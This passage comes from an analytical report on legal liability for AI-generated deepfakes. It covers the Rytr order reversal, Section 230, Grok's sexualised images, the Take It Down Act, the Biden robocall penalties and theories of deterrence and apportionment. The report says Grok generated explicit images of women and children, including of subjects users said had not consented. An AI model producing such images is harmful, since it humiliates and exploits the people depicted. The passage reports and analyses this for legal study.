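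The FTC cancelled that order a year later, on 22 December 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, was by then chairman, and the White House had told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the theory, and explains why Rytr fitted none of them:

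- A supplier writes deceptive marketing material and gives it to sellers. Rytr's customers might have written false reviews with its tool, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr had created deceptive marketing itself.
- A product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had an honest use, because a real customer could ask it for a first draft and then correct it.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint showed that some users had produced huge numbers of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published one.

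The FTC also rejected the claim that the service was unfair. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. The complaint had shown no injury and included no serious assessment of the benefits. Ferguson argued that the original reasoning would also condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else that could help produce a false advertisement.

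His objection about missing evidence is stronger than the comparison with pencils. The FTC had not identified a single fake review that reached a customer, a serious gap in a case about deceiving customers. But unlike a pencil, Rytr's software made up details itself, such as those of a meal the user never ate, and the company could see when one account requested thousands of reviews. If the FTC had connected those requests to published fakes, the knowledge branch of the theory might have fitted well.

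Rytr agreed both to the original order and to its removal, so no court tested either position. The reversal also leaves the legal theory in place. A voice-cloning company could argue, as Rytr could, that its product is not inherently deceptive, because people use cloned voices for narration and dubbing. It would be more exposed to liability if it kept serving a customer it knew was running a scam.

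A company's knowledge is harder to define when software does all the checking. In *Bouck*, Meta said that no human had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. Judge Seeborg found that response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to have software do the first review. Goldman, a law professor, criticises the judge for passing quickly over the difficult question of when a company counts as knowing what its software has processed. His criticism is fair, but a rule that such processing does not count as knowledge would give developers the same incentive not to look that calling platforms have.

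Consumer groups still want the FTC to act, and more than 75,000 people have backed Consumer Reports' request that it investigate voice-cloning companies (Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). After the Rytr reversal, state law may be more promising. The complaint about Speechify cites Pennsylvania, Washington and Tennessee statutes against unauthorised digital likenesses. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers software, but only if its primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, and a general voice service can deny that its software meets this test.

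### Section 230 and generated content

Section 230, which Lingo invoked against the League's election-law claims, can defeat many claims against developers before a court considers their merits. It covers only information provided by "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company is therefore usually protected when it hosts a user's post, but not for content it helped create.

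A developer's best argument is that the user creates the content and the model only carries out instructions. Carpenter supplied Kramer's words and chose whose voice would speak them, and the software would have read harmless text the same way. The statute also protects providers of software that can "translate" or "reorganize" content, and a developer could argue that turning text into speech is a form of translation. If every contribution by software made its provider a creator, a website might lose its immunity just for correcting users' spelling.

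The argument against immunity is that the company's own model produced the output. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A spelling corrector doesn't do that, but a voice engine might, because Kramer's script became an impersonation only when the software made it sound like the president. The Consumer Federation of America adds that its complaint targets Speechify's own design choices, relying on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court denied Snap immunity over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

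The opposing argument is probably better for most generated images and voices. It is weaker where a model repeats a user's words or a source's text almost exactly, and a court could reasonably divide a single output into protected and unprotected parts.

Two rulings by Judge Seeborg on 24 March 2026 show how the distinction can work. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative, which generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the new language was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses appeared in similar advertisements complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had created the advertisements and Meta had only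 distributed them.

*Bouck* is the clearest ruling so far on generated content, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that it came at an early stage and does not bind other courts. On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the case for a different reason. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the investors were really complaining about Meta's own false statements in connection with securities, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Another judge reached the same conclusion in two related cases in July. The bar applies only to investment cases, so it wouldn't protect a company whose model cloned a voice or undressed someone in a photograph.

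Companies that only host deepfakes remain in a stronger legal position than companies that also generate them. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates near an election (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). He relied on Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Musk's social network X was one of the challengers, and five months later it was hosting images made by a related company's model.

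### The Grok images

X added Grok in December 2024. Paying users could tag the chatbot in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and the result would appear as a public reply. In December 2025 the feature opened to everyone on X, and users asked it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

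In the days between, Grok produced hundreds of thousands of explicit images, according to lawyers for some of the people pictured. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, based on work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Center estimated its figure from a sample, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

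Grok's developer, xAI, and its host, X, belonged to the same group, unlike the company that made the voice in New Hampshire and those that delivered it. Grok's own account also posted the images. X therefore can't easily describe them as ordinary user posts. It might still argue that xAI, as a separate company, was "another information content provider" under Section 230. The plaintiffs in the main class action have avoided that argument by suing only xAI.

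British law creates the opposite problem. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). But Ofcom said in February that the case does not cover xAI (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore investigate whether X controlled the spread of the images, but it has much less power over a standalone chatbot that makes them for one user. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation, which may partly fill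 the gap.

Ofcom's case moved to a new phase on 14 October. X had changed its systems to keep pornography from children and unverified users, so the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before imposing a fine.

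The European Commission's investigation had produced no result by 3 December. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle writes that X had published three annual risk reports and none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or a system closely related to it. Her reading is convincing, because a platform could otherwise avoid the duty by giving a risky feature to an affiliate. In the same week, an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. It applies to the tool whether or not anyone posts the images.

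The American lawsuits have moved slowly as well. Jane Doe's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in San José on 23 January, accuses xAI of selling a product that humiliates and exploits women. It also alleges that xAI knew of the danger and failed to install safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three Tennessee teenagers filed another case in California in March, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a possible test of Section 230.

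By the summer, the San José case had four plaintiffs and had stalled over where it should be heard. xAI wanted to move it to Texas because three of the plaintiffs used X and had, it said, accepted terms requiring them to sue there. The fourth plaintiff's claim shows why such terms cannot settle what a developer owes to outsiders. She alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. The suit does not describe her as an X user, and nobody shared those images on X. Any claim she has must therefore concern the making of the images, and a rule requiring social networks to remove them would not have helped her.

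### Removal under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, is the main federal law on intimate deepfakes. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

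The victim, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces the duty. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

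The removal duty was not yet in force when Grok's images spread in January. It would have set a firm deadline for removing only some of them, because the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of someone in a bikini may be humiliating and still fall outside it. The Act also doesn't cover cloned voices, because it applies only to visual material.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish several responses to harm, including "recourse", which stops it, and "reparation", which compensates for it. The Take It Down Act provides recourse but gives victims no right to sue for reparation. Victims must also find the image and report it before the platform's 48-hour deadline to remove it begins. Developers could prevent the harm by blocking their models from generating the image, but the Act does not require this.

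British regulators are moving towards earlier intervention. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures don't cover creating an image privately, which is left to other laws.

### Lawful uses and downloaded models

Developers and their supporters object that liability for other people's misuse would mostly hurt honest users. Ferguson warned in the Rytr case that the FTC's approach "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Voice software has obvious benefits. Speechify's founder built his product to help with his own dyslexia, and people who lose their speech to illness can use old recordings to keep a version of their voice.

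The burden would depend on the safeguard. A spoken consent statement takes an honest user a minute, but a person who can no longer speak cannot record one, so a service would need another way to verify them. Blocking politicians' voices would affect satirists, and a satire site was among those that challenged California's election law. Filters for scam phrases would also stop a bank from making a training recording about fraud. These burdens support exceptions and narrow rules, but they do little to justify a script check that accepts any words.

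The second objection is that none of these safeguards can stop someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because a user with some skill can remove any filter. Claburn reports that even the Consumer Reports researcher behind the 2025 test acknowledged that freely available cloning software complicates the case for regulating companies, though she still favoured putting pressure on them. Hassan's letter quotes security researchers who found that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could obtain tools to clone a voice in real time.

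The size of this gap is unknown. The FBI attributed $893 million of losses in 2025 to scams involving AI, Axios reports, but the figure does not separate scams that used commercial products from those that used downloaded models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that such misuse is well documented but that systematic data on its frequency are limited.

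Organised fraudsters can probably run their own models, so safeguards on commercial services would mainly stop people acting on impulse or with little skill. Carpenter's use of a public website suggests that this group matters. Most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images also needed only a photograph and a short request. Developers of models that anyone can download can build in protections before release but have little control afterwards. A negligence or design claim would therefore have to challenge the decision to release the model, and a court would have to weigh one victim's injury against every lawful use that the release made possible.

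## Which penalties were paid, and whether they deter

Neither ElevenLabs nor Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, faced a case over the New Hampshire robocalls, so neither owed a penalty. Steve Kramer faced three cases. He was acquitted at the criminal trial, and he refuses to pay the FCC's fine or the damages a federal court awarded to three voters. Lingo, which had the least contact with the message, is the only party that publicly agreed to pay.

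| Party | Legal charge | Penalty sought | Result | Amount known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Spoofing (FCC) | $6 million | FCC imposed the full sum in September 2024; he refuses to pay | None |
| Steve Kramer | 11 counts of voter suppression, 11 of impersonating a candidate (state) | Up to seven years in prison per suppression count and one year per impersonation count | Jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025 | Nothing due |
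| Steve Kramer | Voter intimidation, unlawful robocalls and two election-law claims (League of Women Voters and three voters) | Damages and an injunction | Default judgment for $22,500 and an injunction in November 2025; he refuses to pay | None |
| Paul Carpenter | None | None | No case | None |
| Voice Broadcasting | The same four civil claims | Damages and an injunction | Consent judgment in May 2025, with no payment | None |
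| Life | The same four civil claims | Damages and an injunction | Same consent judgment | None |
| Lingo | Wrong attestation (FCC) | $2 million | Settled for $1 million in August 2024 | $1 million agreed, payable over a year |
| Lingo | The same four civil claims | Damages and an injunction | Parties agreed to dismiss the claims in March 2025 | No sum made public |
| ElevenLabs | None | None | No case | None |

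In September 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, described Lingo as "ultimately paying $1,000,000". Only the first $100,000 was due by then, so her remark describes the settlement and does not confirm that Lingo paid in full. FCC penalties go to the US Treasury, so neither the voters nor Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer displayed, received any of that money.

### Kramer's three cases

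The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids causing a false number to appear on caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC started with its usual $1,000 for each spoofed call and doubled it because it considered the conduct deliberate, egregious and harmful. It applied that amount to the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. The law allowed up to $14,067 a call, or about $42 million for those calls.

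The violation did not depend on the AI voice, and Kramer would not have broken this law if he had played the fake Biden message from his own number. The FCC did treat the voice as a reason to double the fine, and the voice also helped show that Kramer meant to deceive people.

The evidence about Sullivan is more ambiguous. Kramer told investigators that he used her number because he knew she "would blow it up", and that he picked her partly for her media contacts. The FCC took the first remark to mean that he expected her to receive a stream of confused calls. Both remarks also fit his claim that he wanted to publicize the dangers of AI. But he stayed silent for weeks after the story broke and told Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls, which is odd behavior for someone trying to raise an alarm. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the FCC's charge but never sent a substantive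 answer.

The criminal case went to trial in Belknap County in June 2025. Several county attorneys had brought charges, which the state combined into one trial of 22 counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had grown worried about the lack of rules on AI and had told himself, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign had no part in the scheme.

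Kramer's lawyers argued mainly that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the law on voter suppression did not apply. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, but the state held its primary anyway. The lawyers also said Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that the jurors "apparently agreed".

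They may have, but juries do not give reasons, and these jurors could instead have believed Kramer about his motive. The straw-poll argument seems weaker because New Hampshire ran an ordinary election, Biden won it on write-in votes, and the party later seated the state's delegates. The impersonation argument is better, since courts normally read criminal statutes narrowly and Biden was not on the ballot.

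The acquittal did not end the League of Women Voters' lawsuit. A civil plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt as prosecutors must, and the League relied mostly on different statutes. Kramer wrote about the suit in an email quoted in the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*: "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts". But he had already failed to respond by 29 August 2024, when the court entered his default, more than nine months before the verdict.

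In her October 2025 report to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated $2,500 for each of the three voters: $500 under the telephone statute and $2,000 under the two state laws. She tripled the sum to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Judge McAuliffe's order followed on 21 November, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The nationwide injunction bars Kramer, among other things, from using an automatic dialer for election calls that carry a convincingly faked recording of someone who has not consented, and from displaying misleading phone numbers on election calls. The League had also asked for a general order to obey the relevant statutes. Saint-Marc rejected that as too broad and listed the forbidden acts individually, so that Kramer could tell what would put him in contempt of court.

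### Why Kramer does not yet owe the $6 million

The FCC ordered Kramer to pay within 30 days. Rosenworcel warned people who make such calls that "we will find you and you will pay." On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *FCC v. AT&T* that an FCC forfeiture order does not by itself oblige anyone to pay.

In 2024, in a case unrelated to robocalls, the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. The companies paid, then argued on appeal that the FCC had punished them without a jury, which the Seventh Amendment guarantees in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court barred the securities regulator from imposing penalties for fraud in its own hearings.

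The Court distinguished the two agencies by what each can do about an unpaid penalty. The securities regulator could take the money from a person's wages or tax refund. The FCC cannot, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. Someone who receives a forfeiture order can pay and appeal, or do nothing. If they do nothing, the FCC refers the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue. The defendant can then have a jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until the government wins, the person owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against them in its other proceedings.

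Eight of the nine justices agreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the orders "did not create an obligation to pay" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the reasoning about juries but dissented because the decision left the companies without a refund. According to a Federalist Society summary, he thought the companies had reasonably believed the orders, which commanded payment within 30 days.

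Kramer was therefore within his rights when he ignored the same command. He owes nothing on the $6 million unless the government sues and wins, and it has until late September 2029 to file. A February 2026 update to *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (Werner, 2024) reports that he was still refusing to pay and that the federal government had announced no final resolution. There was still no public sign of a collection suit in early December 2026.

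The government may still sue after a delay of 26 months. It took 28 months to sue Brian Crow, an amateur radio operator, over an $11,500 fine for deliberate interference, based on the dates in ARRL (2017), the news service of the American amateur radio association. It moved faster against Scott Rhodes, who sent thousands of spoofed and inflammatory robocalls in 2018. The FCC fined him in January 2021, and the Justice Department sued that September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man* announces a judgment for the full amount, more than two years after the suit began, but does not mention any payment.

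Rhodes's case also shows that a right to a jury does not always lead to a trial. The government asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial when no important fact is in dispute, and the judge reviewed the evidence afresh and ruled for the government. The government would be tempted to make a similar request in Kramer's case, because his recorded interview settles who chose the number and why he wanted a local one. But judges more often let a jury decide whether someone intended to defraud or harm others, and a New Hampshire jury has already declined to convict Kramer.

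The Justice Department may also decide not to sue, which would make the fine effectively unenforceable, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Loyaan Egal, who co-wrote the article, headed the FCC's Enforcement Bureau when it investigated the New Hampshire calls. The department has to consider its staffing, priorities and the strength of the evidence, and different prosecutors' offices may judge the same case differently.

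The $22,500 is a much smaller sum but easier to enforce. A court ordered it, it carries interest, and the voters can ask for help seizing Kramer's property or wages without waiting for the Justice Department. Their lawyers told the Associated Press that they would explore further action if he did not pay. The FCC's fine also contributed indirectly to the damages, because Saint-Marc cited the agency's findings as "persuasive evidence" that Kramer acted knowingly. This supported tripling the damages, which added $15,000.

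### The expected penalty

A fine of $6 million sounds large enough to discourage anyone who might copy Kramer. Economists, following Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), start instead from the penalty that an offender can expect on average:

**Expected penalty = chance of being caught × chance of being held liable × amount collectible**

The second factor is the chance of liability for someone the authorities have already caught. Take an invented caller who faces a nominal fine of $6 million. Suppose there is a 50% chance that investigators identify him, a 10% chance that a court then holds him liable, and $200,000 that the government could actually collect:

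0.5 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $10,000

If he could pay the whole fine, the expected penalty would be $300,000. Raising the nominal fine to $60 million would not change the expected penalty, because he still has only $200,000. Raising the chance of liability from 10% to 20% would double it to $20,000. The FCC keeps its base fine at $1,000 a call partly because it thinks higher amounts would be unlikely to work better.

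The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the evidence for deterrence is much stronger for the certainty of getting caught than for the severity of the punishment. Traceback matters because it makes getting caught more likely, though it doesn't make the punishment more severe. Investigators identified Kramer within weeks, but more than two years later he had paid nothing.

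The formula leaves out losses other than fines. Kramer spent about a year under indictment and risked decades in prison, and a consultant who becomes known for a hoax may lose clients. Those losses could easily exceed $10,000. The formula also assumes that the offender wants to avoid exposure. If Kramer's own account is true, he wanted attention, so a high chance of discovery would have deterred him less than it would deter a fraudster.

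### Defendants who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell analyzed the third factor. He showed that people who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what a court may order, have less reason to be careful.

Suppose a business with $200,000 has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $30,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $100,000. But the business can lose at most $200,000, so the precaution saves it only $20,000 on average, and a purely self-interested owner will not buy it. The owner also has little reason to buy full insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses the business would never have paid.

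Nobody has shown that Kramer is judgment-proof in this sense. The FCC has to consider a person's ability to pay, but Kramer sent it no evidence of his. He has refused to pay $22,500 as firmly as $6 million, which suggests that he is unwilling more than unable to pay. The distinction matters because a court can eventually force an unwilling debtor to hand over assets only if he has them. A caller abroad may have plenty of money, but in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

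One answer is to require people to show that they have enough money or insurance before they begin a risky activity. Shavell later found (2005) that a minimum-assets rule shuts out some people who would have behaved well, and that insurance weakens the incentive to take care unless the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. Insurance would also be a poor fit for Kramer's scheme, because insurers do not normally cover deliberate wrongdoing.

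Another option is to use penalties that do not depend on money. Prison is the obvious one, but the New Hampshire prosecution failed. The injunction is milder and covers only Kramer's future conduct. If he breaks it, a judge can fine or jail him for contempt, so it could restrain him even if he never pays anyone. It does not bind other consultants, so it does nothing to discourage them.

### Penalising the gatekeepers

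When the wrongdoer cannot pay, the law can turn to a company whose help he needs. Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, called such companies gatekeepers in *Gatekeepers* (1986), because they can prevent a wrong by refusing to take part. Accountants who will not sign false accounts are a familiar example. Kraakman argued that making them liable is worthwhile when four things are true:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves.
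- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- They can stop the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
- Legal rules can get them to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

The robocall cases fit the first two conditions well. Kramer has paid nothing, and carriers and calling platforms earn money from traffic they could refuse. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on the company. Voice Broadcasting could have cheaply checked the recording, and Lingo could have cheaply checked the caller's right to use the number. ElevenLabs could have cheaply blocked the president's voice, but judging every script would have been expensive.

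The third condition is the hardest to meet. Another carrier apparently handled more than half of Kramer's calls, so if Lingo alone had refused, the calls might simply have taken another route. Voice Broadcasting was a better gatekeeper because it placed every call, although Kramer would have had two days to replace it.

Gatekeepers are also easier to collect from, even after *FCC v. AT&T*, although the ruling protects carriers as much as it protects Kramer. If the FCC finalises its proposed $4.5 million penalty against Voxbeam, the carrier that took calls from an unlisted Czech company, Voxbeam can refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. Morgan Lewis points out that defendants may also argue in court that an unclear rule gave them no fair warning. Lingo could have made that argument about its attestations, but it settled almost two years before the ruling.

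But unlike Kramer, a phone company has to deal with the FCC again. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, thinks the agency's chair could leave a company's other requests undecided until it agreed to pay, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026). The FCC can also revoke licences, and it can cut off a small carrier's traffic without collecting any money, as it did with SK Teleco. A company that settles agrees to owe the sum, so the government does not need to prove the original violation to a jury.

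The carriers in *FCC v. AT&T* argued that no carrier had received a jury trial under the FCC's system in 47 years, according to the podcast *The High Court Report*. If that is right, it is probably because carriers often pay or settle, as much as because of any reluctance by the government to sue.

The Justice Department has also acted directly against phone companies that carry robocalls. In a January 2020 complaint against the owner of several small phone companies, it described the case as one of its first two attempts to bar telecoms companies from taking part in robocall fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020). It later sued two more companies, Stratics Networks and Netlatitude, along with telemarketers accused of making millions of illegal calls (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Complaint Against Illegal Robocall Telemarketers and Telecommunications Service Providers*).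 A court order that stops a phone company from carrying these calls works even when the caller has no money or lives abroad.

The first drawback of gatekeeper liability is over-blocking, which means refusing lawful business to avoid a small risk. Suppose a carrier makes a profit of one cent on each call and would pay $2,500, the base fine the FCC has proposed, for each illegal one. If it expected to pay for every illegal call, it would lose money on any customer with more than one illegal call in 250,000. In practice the FCC charges only a sample of the calls in the few cases it brings, so the pressure to block is much weaker. Still, a cautious carrier may refuse a doubtful call, because accepting it would earn one cent and risk far more, and the carrier does not bear the loss when a charity or a small campaign cannot reach people.

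The second drawback is that rejected clients go to less careful firms. If nine of ten platforms offering the same service begin to check recordings, the tenth attracts the clients the others refuse and can charge them more. The consent judgment that the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire entered against Voice Broadcasting and Life has this weakness. An industry-wide rule would reduce the problem if regulators can find and close the worst firms faster than new ones open. Some concentration of bad clients may even help investigators, because a platform that serves mostly scammers is easier to identify than one that serves a few among thousands of honest callers.

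### What the FCC has collected

The best-known figures on collection come from Sarah Krouse's March 2019 article in the Wall Street Journal, *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It's Collected $6,790*. The $208 million covered orders since 2015 under the rules on robocalls and telemarketing, and the FCC had collected about three cents of every $1,000. The FTC had collected $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it in such cases since 2004.

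The FCC's figure is real but somewhat misleading as a collection rate. Two orders from 2018, for $120 million and $82 million, account for nearly all of the $208 million. Both were less than a year old when Krouse wrote, and the Rhodes case shows that the government can take three years just to obtain a judgment. A fair rate would count payments on each fine over at least the five years in which the government may sue.

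The later evidence consists of individual cases, in which payment varied sharply with the type of person or company fined. The FCC fined a group of Texas telemarketers $225 million in 2021 and a car-warranty robocall operation almost $300 million in 2023, both far more than most small callers could pay. Kramer has paid nothing. The big mobile companies paid all $196 million of their fines before contesting them, partly because they thought they had to and partly because they feared for their standing with the public and the FCC.

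Those payments came before *FCC v. AT&T*, and later ones may be slower. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may refuse to pay and wait for a trial, though it adds that lawsuits are expensive and bad for a company's reputation. Peter Hyun, a former deputy chief of the FCC's enforcement bureau, thought the ruling would help the agency in settlement talks, because companies can no longer use the possibility that the Court might abolish the agency's fines as leverage. Both effects are plausible, but refusing to pay is more likely for a defendant with no continuing business before the FCC.

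Congress could let the FCC file its own collection suits, an option the Congressional Research Service lists for agencies generally. The FCC would no longer have to wait for the Justice Department, and someone like Kramer might be more likely to face a trial, but he would not have any more money to pay the penalty.

### Robocall volumes after enforcement

The number of robocalls did not fall steadily from 2019 to 2024, despite the two very large fines. A strong deterrent should have reduced it. YouMail, the call-screening company, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, 50.5 billion in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. The sharpest drop came in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres.

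These totals include lawful reminders from pharmacies and schools, so they are an imprecise measure of illegal calls. The figures for car-warranty calls alone are far more favorable to the FCC. In July 2022 the agency told carriers to stop accepting traffic from the car-warranty operation, which had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. It later reported that warranty calls had fallen by 99%.

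The fine cannot have caused that drop in calls, because the FCC proposed it in December 2022 and imposed it in August 2023, when most of the calls had already stopped. The order to carriers is a much better explanation, and it worked by blocking the calls, whether or not it deterred anyone. But Ohio's attorney general sued the same operation in July 2022, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of the blocking from the effect of the lawsuit.

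A fall in one kind of call also does not show that the callers gave up. YouMail's estimate of total robocalls rose by more than four billion in 2023, the first full year after the warranty calls collapsed. The same people might have switched to another script, others might have replaced them, or lawful calls might have increased. Callers can also move to text messages or live calls, which a robocall count leaves out. Because regulators tend to act when a campaign is at its peak, calls would often decline somewhat even without regulatory action.

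Deterrence is even harder to measure this way for election hoaxes. They are rare, so a year without another fake presidential call would be weak evidence that Kramer's fine had discouraged anyone, and nobody has counted the people who considered making such a call and decided against it.

A better test would compare callers whose carriers the FCC cut off with similar callers whose carriers it left alone. It would follow both groups for a year or more. The Industry Traceback Group's completed traces include some of the customer names the study would need. Matching those names across carriers, and accounting for false names, would show how many customers came back through a different company.

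## Dividing one loss among several contributors

When one wrongdoer does not pay, either the victims go without that money or another contributor pays it. No court had to make that choice after the New Hampshire robocalls, because the three companies settled and left Steve Kramer as the only defendant. If the companies had fought the case and lost, the court might have had to decide how much each owed.

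### Who bears an unpaid share

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only their own share of the loss, and the victim bears any share that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss, but no more, from any one of the wrongdoers. A wrongdoer who pays more than their share can then seek to recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. That claim is worthless against someone who is judgment-proof, so the other wrongdoers bear the risk that one of them has no money.

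Critics of joint and several liability object that a company with 5% of the blame may have to pay for the whole loss because it is the only one with money. Defenders reply that the victim is usually blameless, and that each wrongdoer whose part was necessary caused the whole loss. Most American states now use some mixture of joint and several liability and liability limited to each defendant's share. Under New Hampshire's statute on injury claims, a defendant who is less than 50% at fault is liable only for their own share, while one who is at least 50% at fault may have to pay for everything. The limit for less culpable defendants does not apply to those who knowingly took part in a common plan.

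Those percentages come from comparative fault, under which a jury divides the blame among everyone who contributed, including the victim. A victim who is 10% to blame for a $100,000 loss can recover at most $90,000. Many states deny any recovery to victims who are more than half to blame, and a few deny it to victims who are at all to blame. In many states the jury may also assign a share to someone who is not in court, such as a caller nobody has identified, and under several liability nobody pays that share.

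Almost any jury dividing blame between a careless company and a deliberate wrongdoer will put most of it on the wrongdoer. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, addressed this problem in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). If a company is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong, the Institute would hold it liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. A landlord who ignores a broken lock could therefore owe a tenant the full cost of an attack by an intruder. The rule could also apply to a calling platform, but only if a court first held that the platform had a duty to protect the people it calls.

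### An invented example

Suppose an operator and a calling platform together cause a $60,000 loss. A carrier's false attestation gets more of the calls answered and raises the loss to $100,000. If either the operator or the platform had not taken part, there would have been no loss.

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result. The method adds the parties one at a time and assigns each the amount it adds to the loss. Because that amount depends on which parties were added earlier, the method averages it over every possible order.

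| Order of joining | Operator adds | Platform adds | Carrier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, platform, carrier | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Operator, carrier, platform | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Platform, operator, carrier | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Platform, carrier, operator | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Carrier, operator, platform | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Carrier, platform, operator | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
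| **Average (Shapley share)** | **$43,333** | **$43,333** | **$13,333** |

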